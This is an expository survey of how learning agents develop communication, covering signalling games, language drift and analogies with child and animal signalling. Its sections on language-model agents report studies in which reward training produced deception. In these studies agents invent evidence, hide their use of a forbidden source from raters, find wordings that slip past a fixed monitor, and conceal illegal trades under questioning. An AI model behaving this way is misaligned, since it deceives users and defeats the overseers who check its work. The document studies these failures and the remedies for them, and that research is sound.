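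Reinforcement learning normally gives a listener plenty of feedback, so one that trains against silent senders should learn to distrust them. A listener trained only with teammates that always report may never have encountered a meaningful silence. If its designers then freeze its policy, it cannot learn what a rival's silence implies.

Outside the laboratory, disclosure is often incomplete. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review why sellers don't voluntarily disclose everything and whether governments should require them to. They also ask whether certifiers report quality accurately. The same doubt applies to hardware meant to guarantee a robot's honesty, because the guarantee fails if a seller can forge the proof.

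### The price of revealing what one wants

A negotiator often wants to hide how much it values something, since admitting it invites a higher price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 or 6, each equally likely, and a seller with no use for the item names a single price. If the seller knows the value, it charges exactly that, and the buyer gains nothing. If it doesn't know, it can charge 6 and always sell, or charge 10 and sell half the time, for an average of 5. It therefore charges 6, and a buyer who values the item at 10 gains 4.

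That buyer would lose all 4 points by telling the truth. Silence protects it because the low-value buyer also has no reason to speak and gains nothing whether or not it proves its value. If the low-value buyer received even a small reward for proof, it would disclose its value, and the seller would know that a silent buyer could pay 10.

Secrecy can also prevent a sale. If 80% of buyers value the item at 10 and the rest value it at 6, the seller earns 8 on average by charging 10 and only 6 by charging 6. It charges 10, and the low-value buyers don't buy. If a low-value buyer proved its value, the sale would go through, but the seller would charge 6 and keep the whole benefit. If the rules instead divided the benefit equally, the buyer would gain 3 by proving its value. Whether a truthful message benefits its sender therefore depends on who sets the terms after hearing it, even when the message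 increases the total benefit.

A rival can also exploit knowledge of an agent's disposition. Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial, and in some runs gave each partner a name tag. They then tested a selfish agent against the prosocial partners. With visible proposals and only one prosocial agent in the community, name tags raised the selfish agent's reward from 0.81 to 0.96 of its maximum when it moved first, and from 0.76 to 0.95 when it moved second. The tags contained no information about the partners' rewards. The selfish agent learned from experience which partner was generous, without that partner sending any message about its intentions.

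## Language-model agents trained first to predict and then by reward

Unlike the agents in the negotiation games, which started with meaningless symbols, an agent built on a language model starts with words that people already understand. It first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Pretraining gives the agent a language that trial and error on one task would almost certainly never produce, and through reward the agent learns to use that language for a purpose.

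Pretraining and reward training resemble representational and goal-directed training, but a model can predict text well without describing the present situation accurately. Suppose a language model has read thousands of scouts' reports and must continue the sentence "This morning the left road is". The best prediction depends on how often "clear" and "blocked" followed such words in the reports, not on the road's condition today. If the prompt also includes what the scout saw, the prediction will usually match it, because most reports match what their writers saw. But if the prompt reads like the diary of a scout who collects tolls, the best prediction may be a lie. Pretraining gives words stable meanings, but it doesn't penalise a message for misdescribing what the agent currently observes.

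### What to say and how to say it

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) separates learning how to say something from learning what to say. Its agents learned the first from examples of English and the second from reward. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick out that scene. The examples were captions that people had written for single scenes. Captioning is representational in the full sense, because it trains the words to fit a picture.

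A caption can be true of a scene without distinguishing it from a similar one. Human listeners picked the right scene from a pair of similar ones 81% of the time when a human speaker sent a random human-written caption, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see both scenes and choose a caption to tell them apart. Reward was meant to teach the agents to choose captions this way. The table shows how often listeners were right on the similar pairs.

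| How the speaker learned | Listener trained with the speaker | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drifting | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among them | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained only on reward did best with its own listener, but people could only guess what it meant. In three of the four speakers that combined the training signals, reward made the messages less useful to people than plain captions.

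### How reward changes a language

Researchers call this language drift. It can affect grammar. One speaker, trained on captions and then by reward, produced "it is camping camping". Drift can also change what a word refers to, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified pragmatic drift, in which a speaker and its listener attach more meaning to a sentence than a person would.

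To isolate pragmatic drift, they let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the speaker's rule for choosing captions, its own listener identified the scene correctly 88% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. When reward also adjusted both agents' image networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and its listener still chose correctly. The two agents had apparently attached some private meaning to the sentence, such as the colour of the hat.

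One common restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let $\pi_0(m)$ be the probability that the original model sends message $m$, $\pi(m)$ the probability after training, and $R(m)$ the reward. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(m)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

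$$\pi(m)\propto\pi_0(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}.$$

Random strings of words stay rare because the original model almost never produces them. It is more likely to produce a fluent lie, so reward can more easily make such lies common. Suppose the left road is blocked, the original model reports this correctly 90% of the time, and the false report "left is clear" receives 1 more unit of reward than the true one. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model lies 45% of the time, and with $\beta=0.2$ it lies 94% of the time.

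Another restraint is to freeze the captioning network and let reward train only the choice among its captions. Lazaridou and colleagues' most successful speaker draws 20 captions $s$ and scores each by

$$p(\text{target}\mid s,\text{both scenes})\times p(s\mid\text{target scene}).$$

Reward trains the first factor, which estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after hearing $s$. The frozen captioner supplies the second, the caption probability. Suppose "Mike has a hat" has a caption probability of 0.6 but fits both scenes, so the listener would be right half the time. Its score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. "Jenny is by the fire" has a caption probability of only 0.4 but would lead the listener to the right scene 95% of the time, so it scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and is chosen. Reward affects only which of the captioner's descriptions is chosen. This was the only combined method in which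 people did clearly better than the speaker's own listener.

The researchers also tried a listener trained on human captions and then frozen, so that it couldn't develop a private code with the speaker. This raised human accuracy from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the drift penalty, but made little difference to the speaker that chose among captions.

### A reward for changing beliefs

In the caption game, the speaker knows the answer and shares the listener's goal. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, based on the video game Among Us, in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the survivors discuss it in English and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor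 or finishing their tasks.

Between messages, the game asks each living crewmate who the impostor is. If $q$ is the true answer and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, training lowers

$$-\log\pi(q\mid\tau).$$

This listening loss is representational, since it trains the crewmate to infer a fact about the world and doesn't depend on how anyone else reacts. It is stricter than Eccles and colleagues' listening term, which favoured any change in behaviour, right or wrong. The speaking reward is goal-directed. If $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates assign to the true impostor, the crewmate that has just spoken earns

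$$B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}.$$

The impostor's training reverses the sign, so it earns reward for making the crewmates' beliefs less accurate.

Crewmates trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening loss, even crewmates that could identify impostors at the start soon forgot how and voted at random. Winning is a poor measure of how well a crewmate voted, because it can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and still win. Sarkar and colleagues found that training crewmates to listen also improved what they said, since the same network did both. Crewmates often shared their suspicions without being rewarded for doing so.

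The speaking reward depends on whether the listeners' conclusion is true, but not on whether the evidence is. Suppose three crewmates each give the true impostor, Green, a probability of 0.3. An honest remark that Green was near the body might raise each probability to 0.4, for a total reward of 0.3. A false claim to have witnessed the murder might raise each to 0.7, for a total reward of 1.2. The trained crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real impostor. The researchers could not tell whether this came from a small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models.

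Sarkar and colleagues also trained the model to predict its next observation, which kept its messages in the style of the game's own reports, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". Such messages can still be false. Without a strong enough drift penalty, the discussions turned into random tokens. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. The researchers prevented this by freezing one crewmate, so the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

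Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, similarly found that rewarding only wins and losses was unreliable across six games. The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, which can win by identifying one hidden opponent at the end. It improved steadily while its messages shrank to brief statements of agreement, because its reward depended on what it inferred and hardly at all on what it said.

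Zhang and colleagues also rewarded influence directly. In One Night Werewolf, a player called the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the others vote for someone else. They rewarded the Minion for drawing votes to an innocent player of its choice. All five models they tested improved at this, by 2.1% to 28.7%. This is manipulation by the gain-and-loss definition, since the Minion's side wins when the others vote wrongly. They did not report how often the Minion's statements were false.

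### When the rater sees only the result

A model's listener can also be the person or program that scores its work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, studied raters who see an agent's final result but not everything it did. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its value as the rater sees it, and $\Delta=J_{\text{obs}}-J$ the rater's error. If a bad policy $b$ looks at least as good as a good policy $g$, then

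$$\Delta(b)-\Delta(g)\ge J(g)-J(b).$$

The bad policy has to gain at least as much from the rater's errors as it loses in true value. Reward training will find such a policy if hiding something is easier than doing the task well.

Li and colleagues trained three small language models on three tasks. In SearchQA, an agent answers questions by searching, but it also has access to a forbidden source containing the correct answers. In WebShop, it buys products that match an instruction and has two restricted tools that make this easier. In a role-playing task, a user questions the agent, which plays a professional with a hidden bad motive or a mistake only it knows about. For this task, a separate model scores the agent's answers, and another language model judges whether they are deceptive. The judge agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples.

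The table compares the models before training, after training for task success, and after the researchers' remedy.

| Measure | Model | Before | After reward training | After remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA: used forbidden source | Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SearchQA: hid that use | Gemma-3-4B | 0.1% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
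| | Qwen3-4B | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Role-playing: deceptive answers | Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 7.2% |

Li and colleagues write that reward training drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but their figures show this clearly only for SearchQA. In role-playing, deception was common before training and fell in both Qwen models. In WebShop, agents used the restricted tools less often after training, about once per purchase, though they almost never succeeded without them. The SearchQA figure counts broken rules rather than false messages. Agents presented forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases, up sharply from almost none.

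The remedy adds a monitor, another language model that reads the full record of what the agent did. The monitor quotes the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and explains the connection. A fixed verifier checks that the quotations appear in the record and that they support the accusation. The monitor earns reward for claims that pass and loses reward for claims that don't. The agent's reward becomes

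$$R_{\text{obs}}-\lambda V,$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score for a proven deception, between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues point out that when task rewards also lie between 0 and 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 cancels the gain from deceiving. That assumes the system catches every deception. One version of the verifier confirmed about 76%, and at that rate $\lambda$ would have to exceed $1/0.76\approx1.3$ to cancel a full point of gain.

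The monitor keeps training as the agent changes, which proved essential. Against a fixed monitor, deception fell, then rose as agents found wordings that got past it. Some attributed an audit to unrelated causes, and others admitted a deliberate act but called it an accident. With Qwen3-8B, an untrained version of the same monitor left role-playing deception at 96.6%. Adding general safety training to the task reward left use of the forbidden source at 99.8% or higher in all three models. With the trained monitor, agents gave correct answers without the forbidden source 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. A monitor less than half the agent's size worked about as well.

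The agents' reports are still goal-directed after this treatment. They became more honest because deception no longer earned reward, and removing that reward requires a monitor with access to the full record. The driver in the valley has no such record of what the scout saw.

### Agents that were only told about an incentive

Other experiments from 2026 gave language models a role and a goal in the prompt without training them on the task. The models' developers had already trained them, usually with some reward for helpful answers. Their behaviour shows how such models handle a conflict of interest, but it can't show whether rewarding task success makes messages less truthful.

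One of these is the game from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* in which an intermediary tells its partner what each site is worth. The intermediary's instructions put the team's score first and its own second. Over eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false. In one round, the two best sites were worth 2 and 1. The intermediary reported the better one as 0 and the other as 2, its partner took the site worth 1, and the intermediary took the site worth 2. The team's total was 3, the same as if the partner had known the truth and taken the better site, so the lie moved one point from the partner to the intermediary without breaking the instruction to put the team first. The experiment had no version in which the intermediary was instructed to consider only the team's score, so it is unclear how many of the false reports were mistakes.

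*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games of Among Us, each played by four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. Another language model labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, and only 2.2% as false statements. The amount of each type of deception didn't predict who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The study attributes this to social pressure, but such games may also contain more discussion. The impostors seem to have lied less openly than Sarkar and colleagues' trained agents, but the models and rules differ too much to conclude that reward caused the difference.

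In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini compete for resources while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Agents could announce whom they would attack next, and the researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. By this measure, agents lied even without permission, and permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion. The measure is too broad, because an agent may honestly announce an attack and then change its mind after reading its neighbours' announcements.

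Even unreliable announcements reduced the share of games that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, although the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. When Bhandary and colleagues showed agents how often each neighbour had done what it announced, extinction fell from 13% to zero.

Language models may deceive more often when they work in teams. In *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), they managed a simulated portfolio and received an illegal tip about a merger. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams of three in 68.2%. Single agents then hid the reason in their report and kept hiding it under direct questioning in 31.0% of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. That is 88% of the single agents' illegal trades and 91% of the teams', so teams deceived more mainly because they traded illegally more often.

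Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on examples of honest answers unrelated to trading. Illegal trades by teams fell to 37% of runs and sustained deception to 30%. Teams that still traded on the tip kept up the deception about 81% of the time, so the honesty training worked more by preventing the misconduct than by getting agents to admit it.

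## Comparisons with how children and animals communicate

Two of the papers behind the distinction between representational and goal-directed messages make comparisons with human language or its origins, but neither comparison fits the works cited for it very well. Research on infants, word learning and signalling games offers closer parallels.

### Two theories of language, not two kinds of message

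Agents in MAMBA broadcast the latent states of their world models. Egorov and Shpilman, who present the method, write that language theory mirrors their two kinds of communication as "representation and acquisition theories respectively". They cite *Language Emergence* (Ellis and Larsen-Freeman, 2006), the introduction to a journal issue on applied linguistics.

Ellis and Larsen-Freeman distinguish a theory of representation, or property theory, which describes what a speaker knows about a language, from a theory of acquisition, or transition theory, which explains how the speaker came to know it. This differs from the distinction between representational and goal-directed messages, because each theory has to cover both kinds. A property theory of English must account for both "the left road is clear" and "go left", and a transition theory must explain how a child masters both. For artificial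 agents, a property theory would describe the finished code of either MAMBA or DIAL, and a transition theory would explain how training produced it.

Ellis and Larsen-Freeman also want to merge the two kinds of theory. The two kinds are the first pair in their list of opposites from their field, and they regard the opposites in each pair as "more mutually dependent than mutually exclusive". The list doesn't include describing and requesting as a pair.

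Their account of human learning doesn't divide neatly into two training signals either. They discuss an analysis of 12 studies, covering 924 learners, of the order in which people learn English grammatical forms such as the plural "-s". The order correlated at 0.63 with how easy a form is to hear, 0.44 with how often it occurs and 0.41 with how regular its sound is. Five such factors together explained 71% of the variation. Learners also get feedback from conversation, which moves on if they are understood. If they aren't, the other person may ask what they meant or rephrase it. Learners therefore learn both from how others use words and from whether others understand their own.

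MAMBA's design and results don't depend on the mistaken comparison. But without it, there is one less reason to think that descriptive messages suit the environment and reward-trained messages suit the task.

### Did communication begin with sounds from the environment?

Lin and colleagues question whether agents need to invent a code by trial and error. They write that studies in cognitive science and evolutionary linguistics support the view that communication began with sounds that already had a meaning in the physical environment, and that creatures then adapted to interpret them. Their agents likewise learn first to describe what they see and then to use each other's descriptions.

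They cite four works, which mostly address other questions. One is James Hurford's 1989 paper on how the ability to learn signs evolved. Its abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, describes simulations of three inborn strategies for learning to communicate by observing others:

- The Imitator copies both how others send signals and how they respond to them.
- The Calculator works out the best response to the signals others send, and the best signals to send given how others respond.
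- The Saussurean copies how others send signals, then interprets what it hears using its own sending code.

The Saussurean strategy, named after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, produced the most successful communicators. Saussureans give a signal the same meaning when they send it as when they receive it. Lin and colleagues' agents lack this property because each has its own code, so an agent might not understand its own message if another agent sent it back.

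*The synthetic modeling of language origins*, a survey of computer models by Steels, includes the explanation that a shared language organises itself through a feedback loop, in which people use a word more when it succeeds, and it succeeds more as more people use it. This process resembles learning from reward more than learning to reconstruct an observation.

The other two works concern learners who are taught existing words. Deb Roy and Alex Pentland's 2002 model learned words from recordings of adults talking to infants, paired with images of objects. In 2000, Luc Steels and Frédéric Kaplan described a robot dog that learned words from a person. They argued that language has to help form a learner's categories, because those a robot forms without it may be useless for communication. In *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, Steels similarly argues that language gives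 a learner feedback and narrows the representations it might form. This is nearly the reverse of Lin and colleagues' order, in which the representation comes first.

The results with autoencoders show that language doesn't always have to come first, since agents communicated using codes they had formed without feedback from listeners. But those agents had the same network design and reconstruction loss, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation, whereas a person and a robot dog have much less in common.

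The comparison with nature has two other weaknesses. Lin and colleagues note that physical limits help animals to reach a common code, because a species can make only certain sounds, which carry a limited distance. Their agents' binary symbols have no such physical limits. Animals can also use a signal with a stable meaning to deceive others. Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that follow other animals as they forage, sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator and take the food that the others drop as they flee. The autoencoder experiments don't depend on how communication began, because they directly test whether messages trained in this way help agents complete tasks.

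### What learners gain from a consistent speaker

Children learn a language from people who already speak it, rather than inventing one with a partner who is also starting from nothing. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, tested how much a consistent speaker helps artificial listeners.

The speaker saw a small grid and a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks. It sent one message of up to 20 symbols, and the listener then had to carry out the whole task. Tasks varied in the colour and number of blocks and in the mission, which was to collect the blocks, paint them or bring them to a drop zone. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

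| Colours, numbers, missions | Different tasks | Ordinary reward training | Fixed random code | Consistent speaker, trained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 8 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 8, 3, 1 | 24 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 3, 2 | 18 | 13% | 35% | 95% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 5% | 22% | 93% |

The fixed code permanently assigned each task its own random string of symbols. With one mission, the listener learned all 24 tasks using this code, while ordinary reward training mostly failed. Much of the difficulty in reward training therefore comes from the speaker changing its code while the listener is learning it.

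The fixed code stopped working when there was more than one mission. Its strings had no parts in common, so knowing the string for "collect two red" didn't help the listener understand the one for "paint two red". Bogin and colleagues expect that a larger network with more training could memorise the strings. But the number of strings can't be the whole problem, because the listener did worse with 18 tasks and two missions than with 24 tasks and one mission.

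The most successful speaker was both consistent and adaptable. It first learned to do the tasks alone, which gave it an internal representation of each goal. It then built messages symbol by symbol, choosing messages whose representation was closest to the goal's. Training moved the two representations closer together after a success and further apart after a failure. Similar goals therefore tended to produce similar messages from the start, but reward could still change the code. In one case, the speaker used 7 for yellow, 2 for red and 0 for "two", so "7, 0" meant two yellow blocks. The speaker learned this code through reward and was never trained to describe anything, so consistency is not an advantage unique to representational messages.

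Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied communities of agents. A speaker names one object in a scene with a single symbol, and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker learns from reward. The listener learns which object was meant and also to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Every agent plays both roles using the same internal representations, much as in Hurford's Saussurean strategy.

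In communities of ten agents that named colours, two agents chose the same symbol for the same scene 93% of the time with imitation and 76% of the time without it. Communication succeeded more than 99% of the time in both cases. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, they still succeeded 97% of the time, even though two speakers agreed on a symbol only 6% of the time, because each listener had learned every speaker's private code. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a group has a common language.

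A shared language becomes valuable when a new agent joins a community. Toquebiau and colleagues added a newcomer to communities of 100 agents. On average, the newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to understand a language that had formed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when the community had imitated most strongly. They attribute the difference partly to the more conventional languages using fewer symbols. This finding has the clearest practical use of all the comparisons with human learning, because it suggests training teams on a shared code if new members will have to join them.

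### Requests, labels and Chomsky's objection

In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner drew a distinction that is closer to the one between goal-directed and representational messages. A thirsty child who says "milk" and gets milk has produced what Skinner called a mand, a word prompted by a need and reinforced by a specific result. A child who sees a carton, says "milk" and gets a smile has produced a tact, a word prompted by an object and reinforced by something unrelated to thirst, such as approval.

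Skinner explained both mands and tacts by reinforcement, so a tact is closer to a goal-directed message than to a representational one, even though it depends on what the speaker sees, as a representational message does. It is like the messages in Foerster and colleagues' digit game, where reward trained agents to tell a partner which digit they saw. Skinner distinguished mands from tacts by what the reward depends on, so his distinction divides goal-directed messages into two groups and does not cover messages from autoencoders.

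Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's whole framework in a 1959 review. He argued that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a precise meaning in experiments with animals but lose it when applied to conversation. Skinner would explain the remark "Dutch" about a painting by some property of the painting. Chomsky replied that the viewer could just as well have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. If psychologists can identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark, they can't use it to predict what anyone will say. He also saw no evidence that children need careful reinforcement from adults to learn a language.

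Chomsky's first objection barely applies to artificial agents, because their designers define the reward as a number and can record every observation. His second still limits what these agents can show about children. When two networks learn 20 symbols from reward, they show that such learning is possible in a small game, not that children learn this way. Ellis and Larsen-Freeman describe a pattern that simple reinforcement explains poorly. Learners often begin with correct forms such as "went", then switch to "goed", which they haven't heard, and later return to "went". They seem to learn a rule and apply it too widely.

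### Pointing to ask and pointing to inform

Infants make requests and share information before they can say much. Psychologists call pointing imperative when an infant wants something and declarative when the infant wants to share interest in something. But an infant who points at a passing dog might only want an adult's attention.

Ulf Liszkowski, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 12-month-old infants. When an infant pointed at an interesting event, the adult responded in one of four ways. In one condition, the adult looked back and forth between the event and the infant and showed interest. In the others, the adult responded warmly to the infant but ignored the event, looked only at the event, or did neither. The warm response should have satisfied infants if they only wanted attention for themselves, and the look alone should have satisfied them if they only wanted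 the adult to look at the event.

Infants pointed on more occasions when the adult shared their interest in the event. When the adult attended only to the infant or only to the event, infants pointed on fewer occasions but repeated the gesture more within each one, as if still trying to get the response they wanted. This supports the idea that infants point because they want to share attention. However, the adult's response seems to have been rewarding in itself, so the experiment doesn't show that infants point without any reward.

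In a 2006 study by the same group, infants aged 12 and 18 months watched an adult search for an object whose location they knew. The infants pointed to it, even though they weren't asking for it themselves. This pointing is representational in that it accurately describes the world, and goal-directed in that the infant selects what to point at according to what the adult needs. An autoencoder doesn't select information according to a receiver's needs. The nearest artificial counterpart is probably Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker, which used reward to choose among captions that a frozen network had generated.

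Helpful pointing doesn't make children reliably truthful. In a 1989 experiment, Michael Lewis and colleagues told three-year-olds not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most of the children peeked, and only a minority of those admitted it. By then the children had learned what the words meant from adults who mostly used them truthfully, so they could make false statements that an adult would understand. A speaker who learns a language through descriptions may still use it to say false things later.

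### Words learned from one child's camera

The strongest evidence that words can be learned without reward comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They matched the video with transcripts of what people were saying. Much as in Lo and colleagues' method, training moved the network's representations of an image and an utterance closer together if they came from the same moment and further apart if they didn't.

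The researchers then tested whether the network could match a word to one of four images from the child's recordings. It was right about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on the same material with the images and utterances shuffled did little better than chance, so the first network had learned from which images and utterances occurred together.

This result supports the idea that a learner can ground words by predicting which sights and words go together, but it covers only the listener's half of communication. The network never spoke or acted, and because it received text, it didn't have to work out where one spoken word ended and the next began. The words also came from adults who shared a language and often talked about what the child could see. Two agents that start with meaningless symbols have no such data to learn from, so the result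 is a better precedent for language-model agents than for agents that have to invent a code. Lin and colleagues' listeners learned from reward, so their results don't depend on this kind of predictive learning.

### "It is raining" or "take the umbrella"

Comparing agents' messages with requests and descriptions assumes that each message can be identified as one or the other. In David Lewis's signalling games, such as the one with the scout and driver, there may be no difference between the two.

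Suppose it is equally likely to be rainy or dry. A sender sees the weather and sends 1 or 0, and a listener takes an umbrella or leaves it. Both earn 1 if the listener takes it in the rain or leaves it on a dry day, and nothing otherwise. In one perfect code, the sender sends 1 when it rains and the listener takes the umbrella on hearing 1. Then

$$P(\text{rain}\mid 1)=1,\qquad P(\text{umbrella}\mid 1)=1.$$

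The symbol identifies the weather and the action equally well, so "it is raining" and "take the umbrella" are both correct translations. The agents' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either one.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1990s that many simple signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. In her view, purely descriptive signals are more sophisticated, because the listener has to combine them with a goal before acting.

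In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys when no predator was present. The monkeys tended to run up into trees when they heard a leopard alarm and to look up when they heard an eagle alarm. The calls alone were enough to produce different responses, but this doesn't show whether a leopard alarm means that a leopard is nearby or that the listener should climb a tree.

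The two readings come apart when weather and action no longer match one to one. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of weather: rain, fierce sun and cloud. An umbrella helps in both rain and sun. If the sender uses 1 for both, the symbol settles the action but leaves one bit of uncertainty about the weather:

$$H(\text{action}\mid1)=0,\qquad H(\text{weather}\mid1)=1.$$

This symbol works as an instruction. If the sender used separate symbols for rain and sun, even though the listener responded to both in the same way, the symbols would work more like reports.

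Now return to rain and dry weather, but suppose the listener is equally likely to be walking or driving, and only the listener knows which. A listener who is driving should leave the umbrella at home. If the sender sends 1 for rain, the uncertainty is reversed:

$$H(\text{weather}\mid1)=0,\qquad H(\text{action}\mid1)=1.$$

A listener that treats the symbol as a report can combine it with its own knowledge and always choose correctly. If it instead treats the symbol as an order to take the umbrella, it is right on every dry day but on only half the rainy ones, for an average of 0.75. It would do just as well by ignoring the sender and always leaving the umbrella behind.

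Lewis similarly proposed that a signal is more like a statement when the listener has to decide what to do about it, and more like a command when the sender has already decided.

Unlike the other comparisons, signalling games have mathematical results that apply directly to artificial agents, including proofs about when simple learners reach a perfect code. They also show that the training signal doesn't determine how a message should be read. In the first umbrella game, a sender trained on reward and a sender trained to reconstruct the weather can learn the same code. In the game with the driver, reward alone favours a symbol that works as a report. A designer who wants reports from reward-trained agents could therefore train the sender with listeners whose circumstances vary in ways the sender can't see, so that no single instruction suits them all.
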